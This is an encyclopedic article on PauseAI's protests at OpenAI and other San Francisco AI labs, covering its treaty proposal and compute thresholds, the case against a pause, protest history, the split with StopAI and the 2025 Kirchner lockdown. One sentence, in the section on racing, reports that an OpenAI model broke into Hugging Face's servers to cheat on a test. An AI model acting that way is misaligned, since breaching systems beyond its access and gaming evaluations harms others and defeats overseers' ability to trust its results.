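# PauseAI's protests in San Francisco at OpenAI and other AI labs

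## PauseAI and its demand for a global pause

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to agree a treaty stopping the training of the most powerful AI systems in every country at once, until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. Its supporters have protested in San Francisco since February 2024, mainly outside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They protest there because OpenAI has its headquarters in the city and because California "is home to virtually all leading AI companies" (PauseAI, 2024). According to PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the group also demonstrates outside labs because a company's reputation affects its customers, investors, staff morale and recruitment.

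### Two organisations with one name

Joep Meindertsma, the head of a Dutch software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he had put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risk from AI, the danger that it will wipe out humanity or permanently take away people's control over their future. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

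PauseAI's name comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published two months earlier, in March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its best model, a week before. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The labs did not pause. Meindertsma's group also called for a pause, but without the six-month period.

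PauseAI Global, the international group, is legally a Dutch foundation. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the foundation to 13 February 2024. Meindertsma now chairs its board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. PauseAI says national groups typically have their own legal entity and website and set their own national strategy.

Of these, PauseAI US matters most in San Francisco. Its founder and director, Holly Elmore, came from a think tank and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she told the podcast The Inside View that she began working on AI in April 2023, prompted by the open letter and by polls that showed wide support for regulation. PauseAI US has said it is legally separate because it lobbies and has to keep closely to American lobbying law. It described the international group as "ideally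 an incubator" for national organisations, which would then run most of the programmes.

The two groups also differ in strategy. PauseAI Global's leaders want to build a mass constituency that politicians can see and count. PauseAI US campaigns for the same treaty but expects to do most of its good by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as respectable, so that milder safety laws become easier to pass. Relations between the groups have since worsened. By September 2026, LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place, had a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. A commenter there suggested that a funder might make a deal with Elmore to transfer the name to the international group.

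### What the treaty would do

PauseAI sets out its demand in the PauseAI Proposal, which it revises from time to time. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI began by calling for a summit of heads of government, like the one held in Britain in the autumn of 2023, to agree on a treaty that all members of the United Nations would have to sign.

The treaty would create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval before starting a large training run and again before releasing the finished model. The agency would approve a release only if independent testers found no dangerous capabilities.

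Above a certain level of power, permission would give way to prohibition. A developer could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model;
- its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs;
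- its developers can expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in images, would stay outside the ban.

PauseAI suggests requiring approval for models above 1 billion parameters, a thousandth of the figure in the ban, though it offers this number only as an example. Under these thresholds, a model with 5 billion parameters would need approval, while one with 2 trillion would be illegal unless its maker could meet a standard of proof that no one has yet met for a system of that kind.

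A common rule of thumb shows where a given model would fall:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to pass through the model and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the limit. Neither model comes near a trillion parameters, so the larger one is over the limit because of its operation count. A smaller model can also exceed the limit if it trains for long enough, as the 70-billion-parameter model would at about 24 trillion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10^22 operations, less than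 a hundredth of the limit, but its developer would still have to apply for approval.

Like PauseAI, the European Union's AI Act uses the figure of 10^25, but it imposes extra duties rather than a ban.

To check that nobody trains models in secret, PauseAI would have inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Governments would track the specialised chips (GPUs) used to train large models, monitor energy use and financial flows, and reward whistleblowers. The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points out that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop. It treats pressure on these companies and their governments as a second route to a pause, alongside the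 treaty.

Meindertsma helped work out enforcement in more detail as a co-author of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a white paper by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) that compares the system to income tax. Rules on who may buy and use how much computing power correspond to the tax code. Licences, identity checks on buyers and limits built into the chips would prevent violations, much as employers withhold tax from wages. Auditors would then check supply chains and computing logs, and regulators would seize illicit chips or fine data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, for instance, hardware that shuts down a cluster of chips when it exceeds the permitted amount of computation, but they concede that some of these mechanisms, especially the hardware ones, are not ready for use.

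### A line that stayed put while the models moved

On 4 February 2025, PauseAI changed its headline demand from a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", as the October text had put it, to "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). The limits on parameters and operations stayed the same. A score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, replaced GPT-4 as the measure of capability. OpenAI had reported about the same score for GPT-4 at its launch, so the capability threshold remained roughly unchanged.

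The diplomatic part of the proposal changed more. By then governments had held three AI summits without producing anything binding, and PauseAI concluded that ordinary treaty-making might be too slow. It asked for a new process that would include both the United States and China, move fast, and give no single country a veto. In the version dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) named the proposed agency the AI Safety Agency. It also proposed that a large enough coalition of countries could block the release of even a safe superhuman system, for reasons that could include the values its makers had instilled in it.

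The level matters because AI companies passed GPT-4 long ago. In 2023 a ban at that level would have frozen the industry roughly where it stood. Today it would forbid a lab to train a model weaker than the ones it already sells, unless the lab could guarantee the model's safety. PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 texts did not expressly cover existing models above the limit, although its rule on testing before release might apply to new versions of them. The meaning of "most powerful" changes as AI advances, but the accompanying numerical limits are fixed, so the demand has become much stricter without anyone tightening it. Elmore avoided this problem when she told The Inside View that she meant a halt to "more advanced AI than we currently have", which takes whatever exists on the day of the halt as the baseline.

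She also called the pause "indefinite", while the website calls it "temporary". The international PauseAI group's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes the pause as "of indeterminate length" and distinguishes it from the six-month pause in the open letter. PauseAI US (2024) likewise wanted an indefinite global pause that would last until the technology is safe. "Indefinite" and "temporary" are close in meaning here because both organisations would end the pause when a condition is met, and neither names a date.

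The condition for ending the pause is less settled. PauseAI writes in one place of a "broad consensus" that developers know how to proceed safely, and in another of waiting until "provably safe AI becomes possible". Proof is a far harder test than consensus, and a pause that ends only with proof might never end. PauseAI accepts this, writing in 2024 that if the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend turns out to be unsolvable, "we should never allow training of such systems". In that case, its temporary pause would be much the same as the permanent ban that StopAI, a more radical Bay Area group, demands from the start.

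### The case against a pause

People who fear AI disagree about a pause. In 2023 a member of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would help.

The most common doubt about a global pause is that governments will never agree to it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* examines a more modest plan than PauseAI's, a coordinated slowdown that would start only when systems reached agreed levels of risk. It concludes that even this is out of reach, because states increasingly connect AI with survival, influence and military advantage. Some supporters of a treaty partly agree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,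 an American group that shares PauseAI's fears, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of computing operations used in training and track chips. The draft presents the scheme as technically sufficient but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

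PauseAI responds by citing the Montreal Protocol and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as precedents. Under the Montreal Protocol, 197 countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and emissions fell by more than 99%. PauseAI also emphasizes the example of human cloning. The United Nations called for a ban in 2005, without a binding treaty. Some 60 countries have since banned cloning in whole or in part, and there is no verified case of a cloned human. PauseAI also cites polls in which nearly 70% of respondents support a pause.

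These examples show that states can give up a technology, but they are weaker evidence that states will give up one on which their largest companies have staked their future. PauseAI argues that AI is in some ways the easier case, since a pause would not take away products that people already use and few companies could lobby against it. The lobbying point has become less convincing, as by 2026 the group's own leaders were describing an industry lobby with significant influence over policymakers. They now put more weight on public pressure. They report that a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with them but could not act without public support, which their protests are meant to build.

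A related worry, which staff at the labs share, is that rivals would race on while those who obeyed a pause stopped. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help slow the industry down. They appealed to government because no company can credibly slow down alone, according to Fortune (2026). Hajdari (2026) wrote in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China was closing the gap and had shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

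PauseAI argues for a treaty because it sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by continuing AI development whatever the others do, although all would be safer if all stopped. The treaty would change these incentives through economic sanctions against countries that break it and, "in extreme cases", military intervention. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could also deny chips to states that refuse to cooperate.

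PauseAI has taken different positions on how many countries a pause needs. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, it maintains that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough to pause the most advanced work, because China and other countries "seem pretty far behind". On its page about the risks of a pause, however, it warns that a national pause could let worse actors develop the most advanced AI first. China is catching up, which supports this warning and makes the 2025 proposal, which requires both the United States and China to take part, the more defensible position.

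A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If engineers found a method that needed a quarter of the computation, an equally capable successor to the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would take 9 × 10^24 operations and fall below the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such advances to make any fixed threshold obsolete soon, and propose that an expert panel lower it whenever a model matches the best earlier results with less computation. PauseAI's own safeguard is the condition on capabilities, which is meant to catch small but dangerous models. PauseAI admits that this condition is "tricky" to enforce, since nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

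PauseAI expects that a potentially superintelligent model might one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on a home computer, and that tracking chips would then achieve little. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of more efficient algorithms and the improvement of chips. In 2024 it compared the publication limits to bans on illegal pornography. By 2026 it preferred the comparison with biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked well. These measures would be much more intrusive than a cap on a few enormous training runs, and they follow directly from the group's forecast.

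AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a global pause is unlikely to achieve its aims, and that even a successful one would be a mistake because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. She has also warned of a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause and developers could leap ahead suddenly when it ends. If the computing performance a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, a dollar will buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one.

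PauseAI has a consistent reply to the overhang objection, which is to pause the relevant hardware research too and keep the pause in place until safety is settled. It expects little secret training because large clusters need special buildings and a lot of power, and it thinks groups without state backing would stay at least a decade behind the big companies. That holds only as long as training stays expensive. Another complaint is that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI answers that the agency could approve particular runs. But the agency may approve runs above the line only if their safety is assured, and the researchers would still be trying to find out how to assure it.

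PauseAI's weakest answer is to the fear of tyranny. It says that it does not want to centralise AI development in one organisation, and the coalition veto of 2026 would spread power over releases more widely. But Belrose is concerned about the enforcers, and that concern becomes more serious with each new thing they must monitor.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals including PauseAI's, favours a milder design with strict oversight above a threshold of computation and the power to order a pause if the risks prove unacceptable. PauseAI expects politicians to weaken its plan in a similar way, and grants that a compromise, such as a national pause or a badly enforced international one, "might end up being worse than having no pause at all". Its only stated protection against that outcome is to be clear and consistent about what it wants.

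## 2023 to early 2025: the first protests at OpenAI and the international protest days

PauseAI's supporters planned a protest at OpenAI almost as soon as the group was founded, even though it wants a treaty, which only governments can sign. The Brussels protest was supposedly PauseAI's first, but the group's list of past protests dates it to 23 May 2023 and includes two earlier entries, one at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

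PauseAI's notice for the San Francisco event, *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), invited people to picket OpenAI's office on 18th Street for three days, starting at one o'clock on a Saturday afternoon. The organisers billed it as the first protest in history about AI safety, though the London picket would have come a day earlier. They chose OpenAI because GPT-4 had put it in the lead and because, in their view, letting outside developers build plugins for its models had sped up the whole field. They professed "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's staff and thought the company well placed to support a pause. They also called for an international summit on AI safety, which did not yet exist. No report of the turnout has been found, and the only sign that the picket went ahead is its inclusion on PauseAI's list.

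### The protest at Meta

The next San Francisco protest, on 29 September 2023, targeted Meta, the owner of Facebook. Holly Elmore, later the head of PauseAI US, organised it. PauseAI's list labels the protest "not officially PauseAI", probably because Elmore was an independent organiser. jacobjacob describes her as "independent" in the introduction to *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation from that autumn.

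Elmore objected to Meta publishing the weights of its models, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, let outsiders use their models only through the companies' own systems. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company and remove its safety measures, and the company cannot recall the copies. Elmore called this "irreversible proliferation". Her press notice, carried in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), set the protest for four o'clock on a Friday at Meta's building on Howard Street. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, confirms that protesters gathered there, but no headcount is available.

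Elmore chose the hour so that protesters could talk to employees on their way home, a method she used again at OpenAI. Employees can avoid the protesters, though, by leaving through another door. In the discussion under her announcement, *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, one reader recalled using a side door during a protest outside a firm where he had once worked, after management suggested it to staff by email.

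Most of that discussion was about wording. The announcement called Meta's current models "fundamentally unsafe". One critic, who also feared future systems, replied that the existing models were nowhere near that dangerous, and that false alarms now would leave campaigners with five or ten years of failed warnings behind them in later debates about extinction. Elmore maintained that the models were already unsafe and that later releases would be worse. A veteran of animal-welfare campaigns defended her, arguing that the public takes away only that a company's AI work is bad, and that precision can wait until someone drafts a law. That may hold for a single protest at a single company, but imprecision is riskier for a movement whose case rests on predictions.

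Elmore did give way on her accusation that Meta falsely called its models open source. She removed the line after the critic pointed out that Meta could respond by opening the models further, the opposite of what she wanted.

Elmore wrote that the protest would be a success even with a dozen people or fewer, if the organisers learned from it and the press came. She said PauseAI's earlier protests had each drawn fewer than ten people, yet Wired and the Guardian had still covered the group.

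### Why the protest days follow the summits

PauseAI held its first international protest day three weeks later, on Saturday 21 October 2023. PauseAI (2023) listed protests in San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The date fell eleven days before the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

PauseAI timed its protests around summits because it wanted a treaty, which governments would have to negotiate together. The event page, *Global Pause AI Protest 10/21*, said action could "realistically only happen on an international level", and PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* said, "The only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit." A small group can also at least hope to reach the few ministers at a summit. Protests could be planned in advance too, since the participants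 at Bletchley Park decided to meet again every six months, first in South Korea and then in a third country, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

The October protesters asked policymakers to restrict AI before training starts, since a finished model is hard to contain. They asked companies that felt trapped in a race to say openly that they would support a pause in principle, and they asked those invited to the summit to put safety ahead of economic growth.

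One participant estimated in a LessWrong thread, *TOMORROW*, that 30 to 40 people came to the San Francisco protest. Perhaps a quarter of the groups walking past took a flier, and some drivers honked in support. He guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest in its two hours. He knew about four-fifths of the protesters personally, from the Bay Area's circles of AI safety researchers and effective altruists, and concluded that PauseAI had not yet sparked an independent movement.

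Elmore put the cash cost of this protest and the one at Meta at around $2,000 each, excluding her own salary. A commenter objected that the protesters bore most of the cost, and that counting their time at $100 an hour would bring the total closer to $10,000. That is slightly high for a two-hour protest, since the time of 35 people would come to $7,000, or $9,000 with the cash. Even at $10,000, the protest cost about $4 for each passer-by who noticed it. Elmore expected most of the audience to see the protest afterwards, through photographs, video and the press.

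Others in the thread objected to protesting at all. One called protest a "symmetric weapon", one that works as well for a bad cause as for a good one. He added that it is hard for a public movement to change its position, and that people with a background in AI safety would do more good by writing papers. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone outside technology circles knew of the extinction argument except from fiction. He argued that if people who claim to believe it never protest, others will reasonably infer that they do not mean it.

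*The International PauseAI Protest*, an essay promoting the October protest day, openly raised such doubts. It asked whether protests would make AI a partisan issue, use up goodwill that researchers needed inside labs and governments, or make a pause look like the policy of extremists. It left those questions open and stated with confidence only that the risk on the current path is unacceptable.

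Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that the October protests had taken place and announced the next one for 1 November at Bletchley Park.

### OpenAI drops its ban on military use

In January 2024 OpenAI gave the San Francisco campaigners a more local grievance by changing its usage policy. Until 10 January the policy had prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and had named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version omitted "military and warfare", but it told users not to harm themselves or others and kept a ban on developing or using weapons. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made public two days later.

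OpenAI first said it had made the change for clarity. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He would not say whether that principle ruled out all military use. He said OpenAI still barred everyone, including armed forces, from using its technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property, or engage in unauthorised activity that breaches the security of a system. In a later email, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work that fitted its mission.

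On 16 January Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, described that work in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She said OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source security software as part of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build programs that find and repair software flaws automatically. OpenAI had also held early talks with the American government about preventing suicide among veterans. She said many people had thought the old "blanket prohibition on military" would exclude such projects.

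Makanju's explanation is more convincing than the one about clarity. A company can make a policy easier to read without dropping a ban, and OpenAI dropped this one when it was already doing work that the ban seemed to forbid. The work was fairly mild, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping with the same DARPA competition.

The critics The Intercept consulted worried more about what the new wording would permit later. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, said the policy now emphasised compliance with the law, and much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed to the difference between "warfare" and "weapons". A model that helps run a command system or process an army's purchase orders is not a weapon, so OpenAI could support a war effort and still claim to follow its own rule.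 That autumn, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that OpenAI seemed to be moving into defence contracting.

### 12 February 2024: the protest at OpenAI

PauseAI US and No AGI, the name Sam Kirchner was then organising under, called a protest at OpenAI's headquarters for Monday 12 February, from 4:30 to 6 p.m., when employees would be going home. Dozens of people came, according to VentureBeat, whose reporter interviewed both organisers.

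The protesters demanded that OpenAI stop working for the military and stop trying to build AGI. The event description focused on the military work, calling on OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. It argued that a company that revises its ethical limits "out of convenience" does not deserve trust.

The demands are only loosely related. OpenAI could have given up every military contract and kept building AGI at the same speed, and a global pause on frontier models would not have stopped the Pentagon from using existing ones. Elmore linked them through the question of who can hold a company to its word. She told VentureBeat that she would be "so happy" if OpenAI gave up its military work, but her larger complaint was that it kept undoing its own commitments. In June 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had boasted that the board could fire him. The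 board did so in November, but he was back within days. Now OpenAI had gone back on its usage policy too. She asked what the point of such policies was if they did not stop OpenAI from doing anything it wanted, and concluded that the industry needed regulation from outside.

OpenAI's January statements do not address this argument. Felix and Makanju said which uses the company still barred and why the newly allowed ones were benign. Even if both points are true, OpenAI could still shorten the list of barred uses again. Elmore overstated her case a little, because a published policy has some force even when the company can rewrite it. Reporters could compare the old wording with the new, and OpenAI had to explain the change within days. But OpenAI suffered only embarrassment and kept the new wording.

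The protesters also pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to quit. Unlike the treaty, this route to a pause relied on the labs' need for scarce and expensive people. PauseAI wrote on X that spring that AGI "requires hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks". Only three months earlier, most of OpenAI's staff had shown their power by threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. But they had used it to bring back the man who was leading the company towards AGI, which suggests they would be hard to persuade. An engineer who resigned alone would also face the problem that PauseAI sees in a national pause, since a competitor could hire a replacement or the same engineer.

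Kirchner and Elmore protested together outside the office but had different goals. Elmore wanted a pause only "until it's safe", so she would accept AGI if someone solved the safety problem. Kirchner told VentureBeat that nobody should build AGI at all. He feared what he called the psychological threat, that if machines do everything for everyone, people will lose their jobs and with them much of the meaning in their lives. Better safety research would not resolve this objection, because even a perfectly safe AGI would take over people's work. He proposed whole brain emulation instead, which means reproducing the workings of a human brain in a computer. He thought this would keep human thought at the centre of intelligence.

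Both organisers wanted OpenAI to stop, so the difference hardly mattered that evening. The partnership was brief, as Kirchner co-founded StopAI later that year. PauseAI US told Transformer, for *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, that it had not worked with StopAI since StopAI was founded.

The protest drew only dozens of people, but in its list of media coverage, PauseAI credits it with articles in Bloomberg, ReadWrite and VentureBeat.

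### 13 May 2024: a dozen people and a new model

PauseAI held its second international protest day on Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the AI summit in Seoul. San Francisco and Berlin were the first two places listed in the announcement (PauseAI, 2024). Gordon (2024) reported in TIME, in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, that protests took place in thirteen countries.

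About a dozen people stood outside OpenAI that morning, according to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience," and another read "When in doubt, pause." The same day, OpenAI held a livestream to present GPT-4o, a faster version of its flagship model that could hold a spoken conversation and read a person's mood from their face. This was the kind of improvement the protesters wanted to prevent, as PauseAI was then asking for a halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI did not reply to KQED's request for comment.

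Liron Shapira, who spoke for PauseAI, told KQED that AI was only "a few more steps" from exceeding human intelligence and that nobody knew how to control such a system. He hoped regulators in Seoul would establish that companies have no right to release increasingly advanced AI on their own authority.

PauseAI's requests to policymakers, companies and summit guests had barely changed since October. According to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024), its main demand of the Seoul summit was the international agency described in its proposal, an idea Altman had also suggested. In a statement addressed to the delegates, Meindertsma said the 22 people in the room were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race".

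That was a lot to expect of the Seoul summit. Fewer people were due to attend than at Bletchley Park, and some of those invited had declined. The summit's main result, Semafor reported, was a new set of safety commitments from sixteen AI companies. Elmore had said in February that she had no faith in companies' promises about their own conduct.

The crowds were small elsewhere too. In London, Gordon found about 20 people chanting outside the government's technology department. Their complaints were more varied than the official demand. A student criticized AI companies for how they treated workers and for taking other people's work to train their models. A freelance writer had seen demand for her services fall since ChatGPT appeared, but said she had come mainly because she feared what future systems might do. DailyAI counted protests in fourteen cities. If London and San Francisco were typical,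 about 170 to 280 people took part worldwide.

Attendance in San Francisco fell from 30 or 40 people in October and dozens in February to about a dozen in May. The comparison is rough, because the October protest was on a Saturday and the May protest was on a Monday morning. The February protest, which was not tied to a summit and was about something OpenAI had just done, may well have been the largest of the three.

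### No San Francisco protest before the Paris summit

The third international round of protests coincided with the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. PauseAI complained that the organisers had filled the agenda with innovation, culture and the future of work and left very little time for safety. It asked delegates to start work on treaties against the most serious risks and to plan the international bodies that would enforce those treaties.

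San Francisco does not seem to have taken part in PauseAI's protests for the Paris AI Summit. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists eighteen cities in sixteen countries, including Paris, London, Kinshasa and N'Djaména, and the only American one is New York. PauseAI NYC's invitation, *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*, mentions seventeen other PauseAI protests, which matches that total. PauseAI was still inviting volunteers to add cities, so a late San Francisco protest is possible, but no record of one has surfaced. PauseAI gave no reason for the city's absence.

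OpenAI's San Francisco office did see a protest that month. StopAI held it, and police arrested three people for blocking the doors.

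## 2024 to 2025: PauseAI's rules for protest and the split with StopAI

PauseAI US would not have let its own volunteers block those doors. Its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law, and it plans protests with the authorities and any security staff at the site. In a November 2025 statement, it said organisers vet the signs people bring and sometimes reject one, for example because a picture of blood might suggest violence. They also forbid figures of speech that someone could take as a threat. One volunteer is responsible for keeping the crowd from blocking the pavement.

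The international group has similar rules. Under PauseAI's code of conduct, protesters promise to avoid verbal and physical aggression, report anyone who breaks the code, and follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. The group justifies nonviolence partly on tactical grounds, calling violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". It also asks protesters to put "action over doom" by talking about solutions.

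Many of PauseAI's protest rules concern how the group looks to outsiders. In its statement of values, PauseAI tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because people often dismiss its concerns as crazy. In its guide for protest organisers, it advises against swearing on signs, since the media often will not publish it, and recommends close-up photographs, which make a crowd look fuller.

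### Why StopAI's founders left

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI. According to PauseAI US, its leaders would not let them take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and blocking the way out, so the two men founded StopAI. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The split happened some time after the joint protest of February 2024.

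Reichstadter already had a record of civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that in April 2022 he held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision ending the constitutional right to abortion. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge, calling it the way to get radical change in the shortest time.

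Kirchner stressed the demand more than the tactics. In a 2024 StopAI press release quoted by WIRED, he said PauseAI might seem radical to people in technology but not to the general public, and that the same was true of stopping AGI altogether. StopAI wants the American government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI and ban the technology permanently, according to its self-description in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Kirchner told KQED that there is no way to prove that something smarter than humans "will stay safe forever". If he is right, PauseAI's pause could become as permanent as StopAI's ban, so the groups differ more on tactics than on demands.

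The two groups also treat the rest of the AI safety world differently. Transformer reports that in February 2025 a StopAI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a murderer. StopAI has even criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known campaigners against building AGI. It does have allies, including the AI researcher David Krueger, who spoke at one of its press conferences in 2026. Elmore has also grown more critical of the effective altruists she came from, but PauseAI US's rules are unlikely to allow her volunteers to storm the stage at their events.

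| | PauseAI US | StopAI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A global pause until AI is safe | A permanent global ban |
| Law | Volunteers sign a promise to obey it | Members break it openly, without violence |
| Targets | AI companies' offices and Congress | AI companies' offices and, more recently, San Francisco City Hall |
| Other AI safety groups | Has roots among them but is increasingly critical; does not work with StopAI | Mostly hostile, with a few allies |

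### Chains, a hunger strike and a subpoena

StopAI blocked OpenAI's doors repeatedly between October 2024 and February 2025. Its members were already facing charges when they returned on 22 February. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front doors, and he and others sat down in front of them.

OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. A protest on the pavement without the chain would have been similar to those PauseAI US holds.

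The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, KQED reported, so it probably disrupted little of OpenAI's work. PauseAI US had protested at the end of a working day, when it was better placed to reach employees. But StopAI also wanted publicity and a trial. The defendants readily admitted blocking the doors. They hoped to put the danger of extinction before what StopAI called "a jury of normal people", which it said had never happened in any court.

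In September 2025 Reichstadter delivered a letter to Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing AI and do everything in his power to end the race. If Amodei refused, Reichstadter wanted him to explain in person what gave him the right to endanger society. California Insider's *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* reports that Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside the company's headquarters, living on electrolytes and vitamins. He stopped after 30 days without a reply. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that he later said he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down".

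StopAI got far more attention in November, when a member of its defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with a subpoena during his public conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The defence wanted Altman to testify about the dangers of AI. He had once said that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". The court threw out the subpoena in December at his lawyers' request.

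### The lockdown of 21 November 2025

On Friday 21 November, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside because of an alleged threat from Kirchner. Just before 11 a.m., someone had called the police about a man making threats near the company's offices in Mission Bay. Goldman reports that callers that day said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". In a police radio recording that WIRED cited, an officer or dispatcher named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons. No attack took place, and OpenAI's security staff later told employees there was no sign of "active threat activity", but advised them to remove their badges when leaving and avoid clothes with the company's logo.

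StopAI had already told the police of its concerns about Kirchner. In a public statement, it said that earlier in the week he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It said he had renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. StopAI said it kept him from the money and expelled him.

By StopAI's account, Kirchner met the group later on the day of the assault, accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Members were in touch with him until Thursday evening and did not believe he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat. On Friday morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and no sign of him. They then alerted security staff at the main AI companies. StopAI said it knew of no specific threat, which appears to conflict with what the callers told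 police.

Kirchner's own account is not available. Hours before the lockdown he posted that he was no longer part of StopAI, and he did not immediately answer WIRED's questions. He failed to appear in court that same Friday over the blockades, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. In 2026, StopAI's members were still appealing to him to get in touch. No court has tested the allegations of assault and threats.

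PauseAI US "categorically" condemned violence and threats. It acknowledged the joint protest of February 2024, which it said it had mainly organised and kept within the law. Elmore had removed Kirchner from the group at least a year before the lockdown, so PauseAI US could truthfully say he was not part of it.

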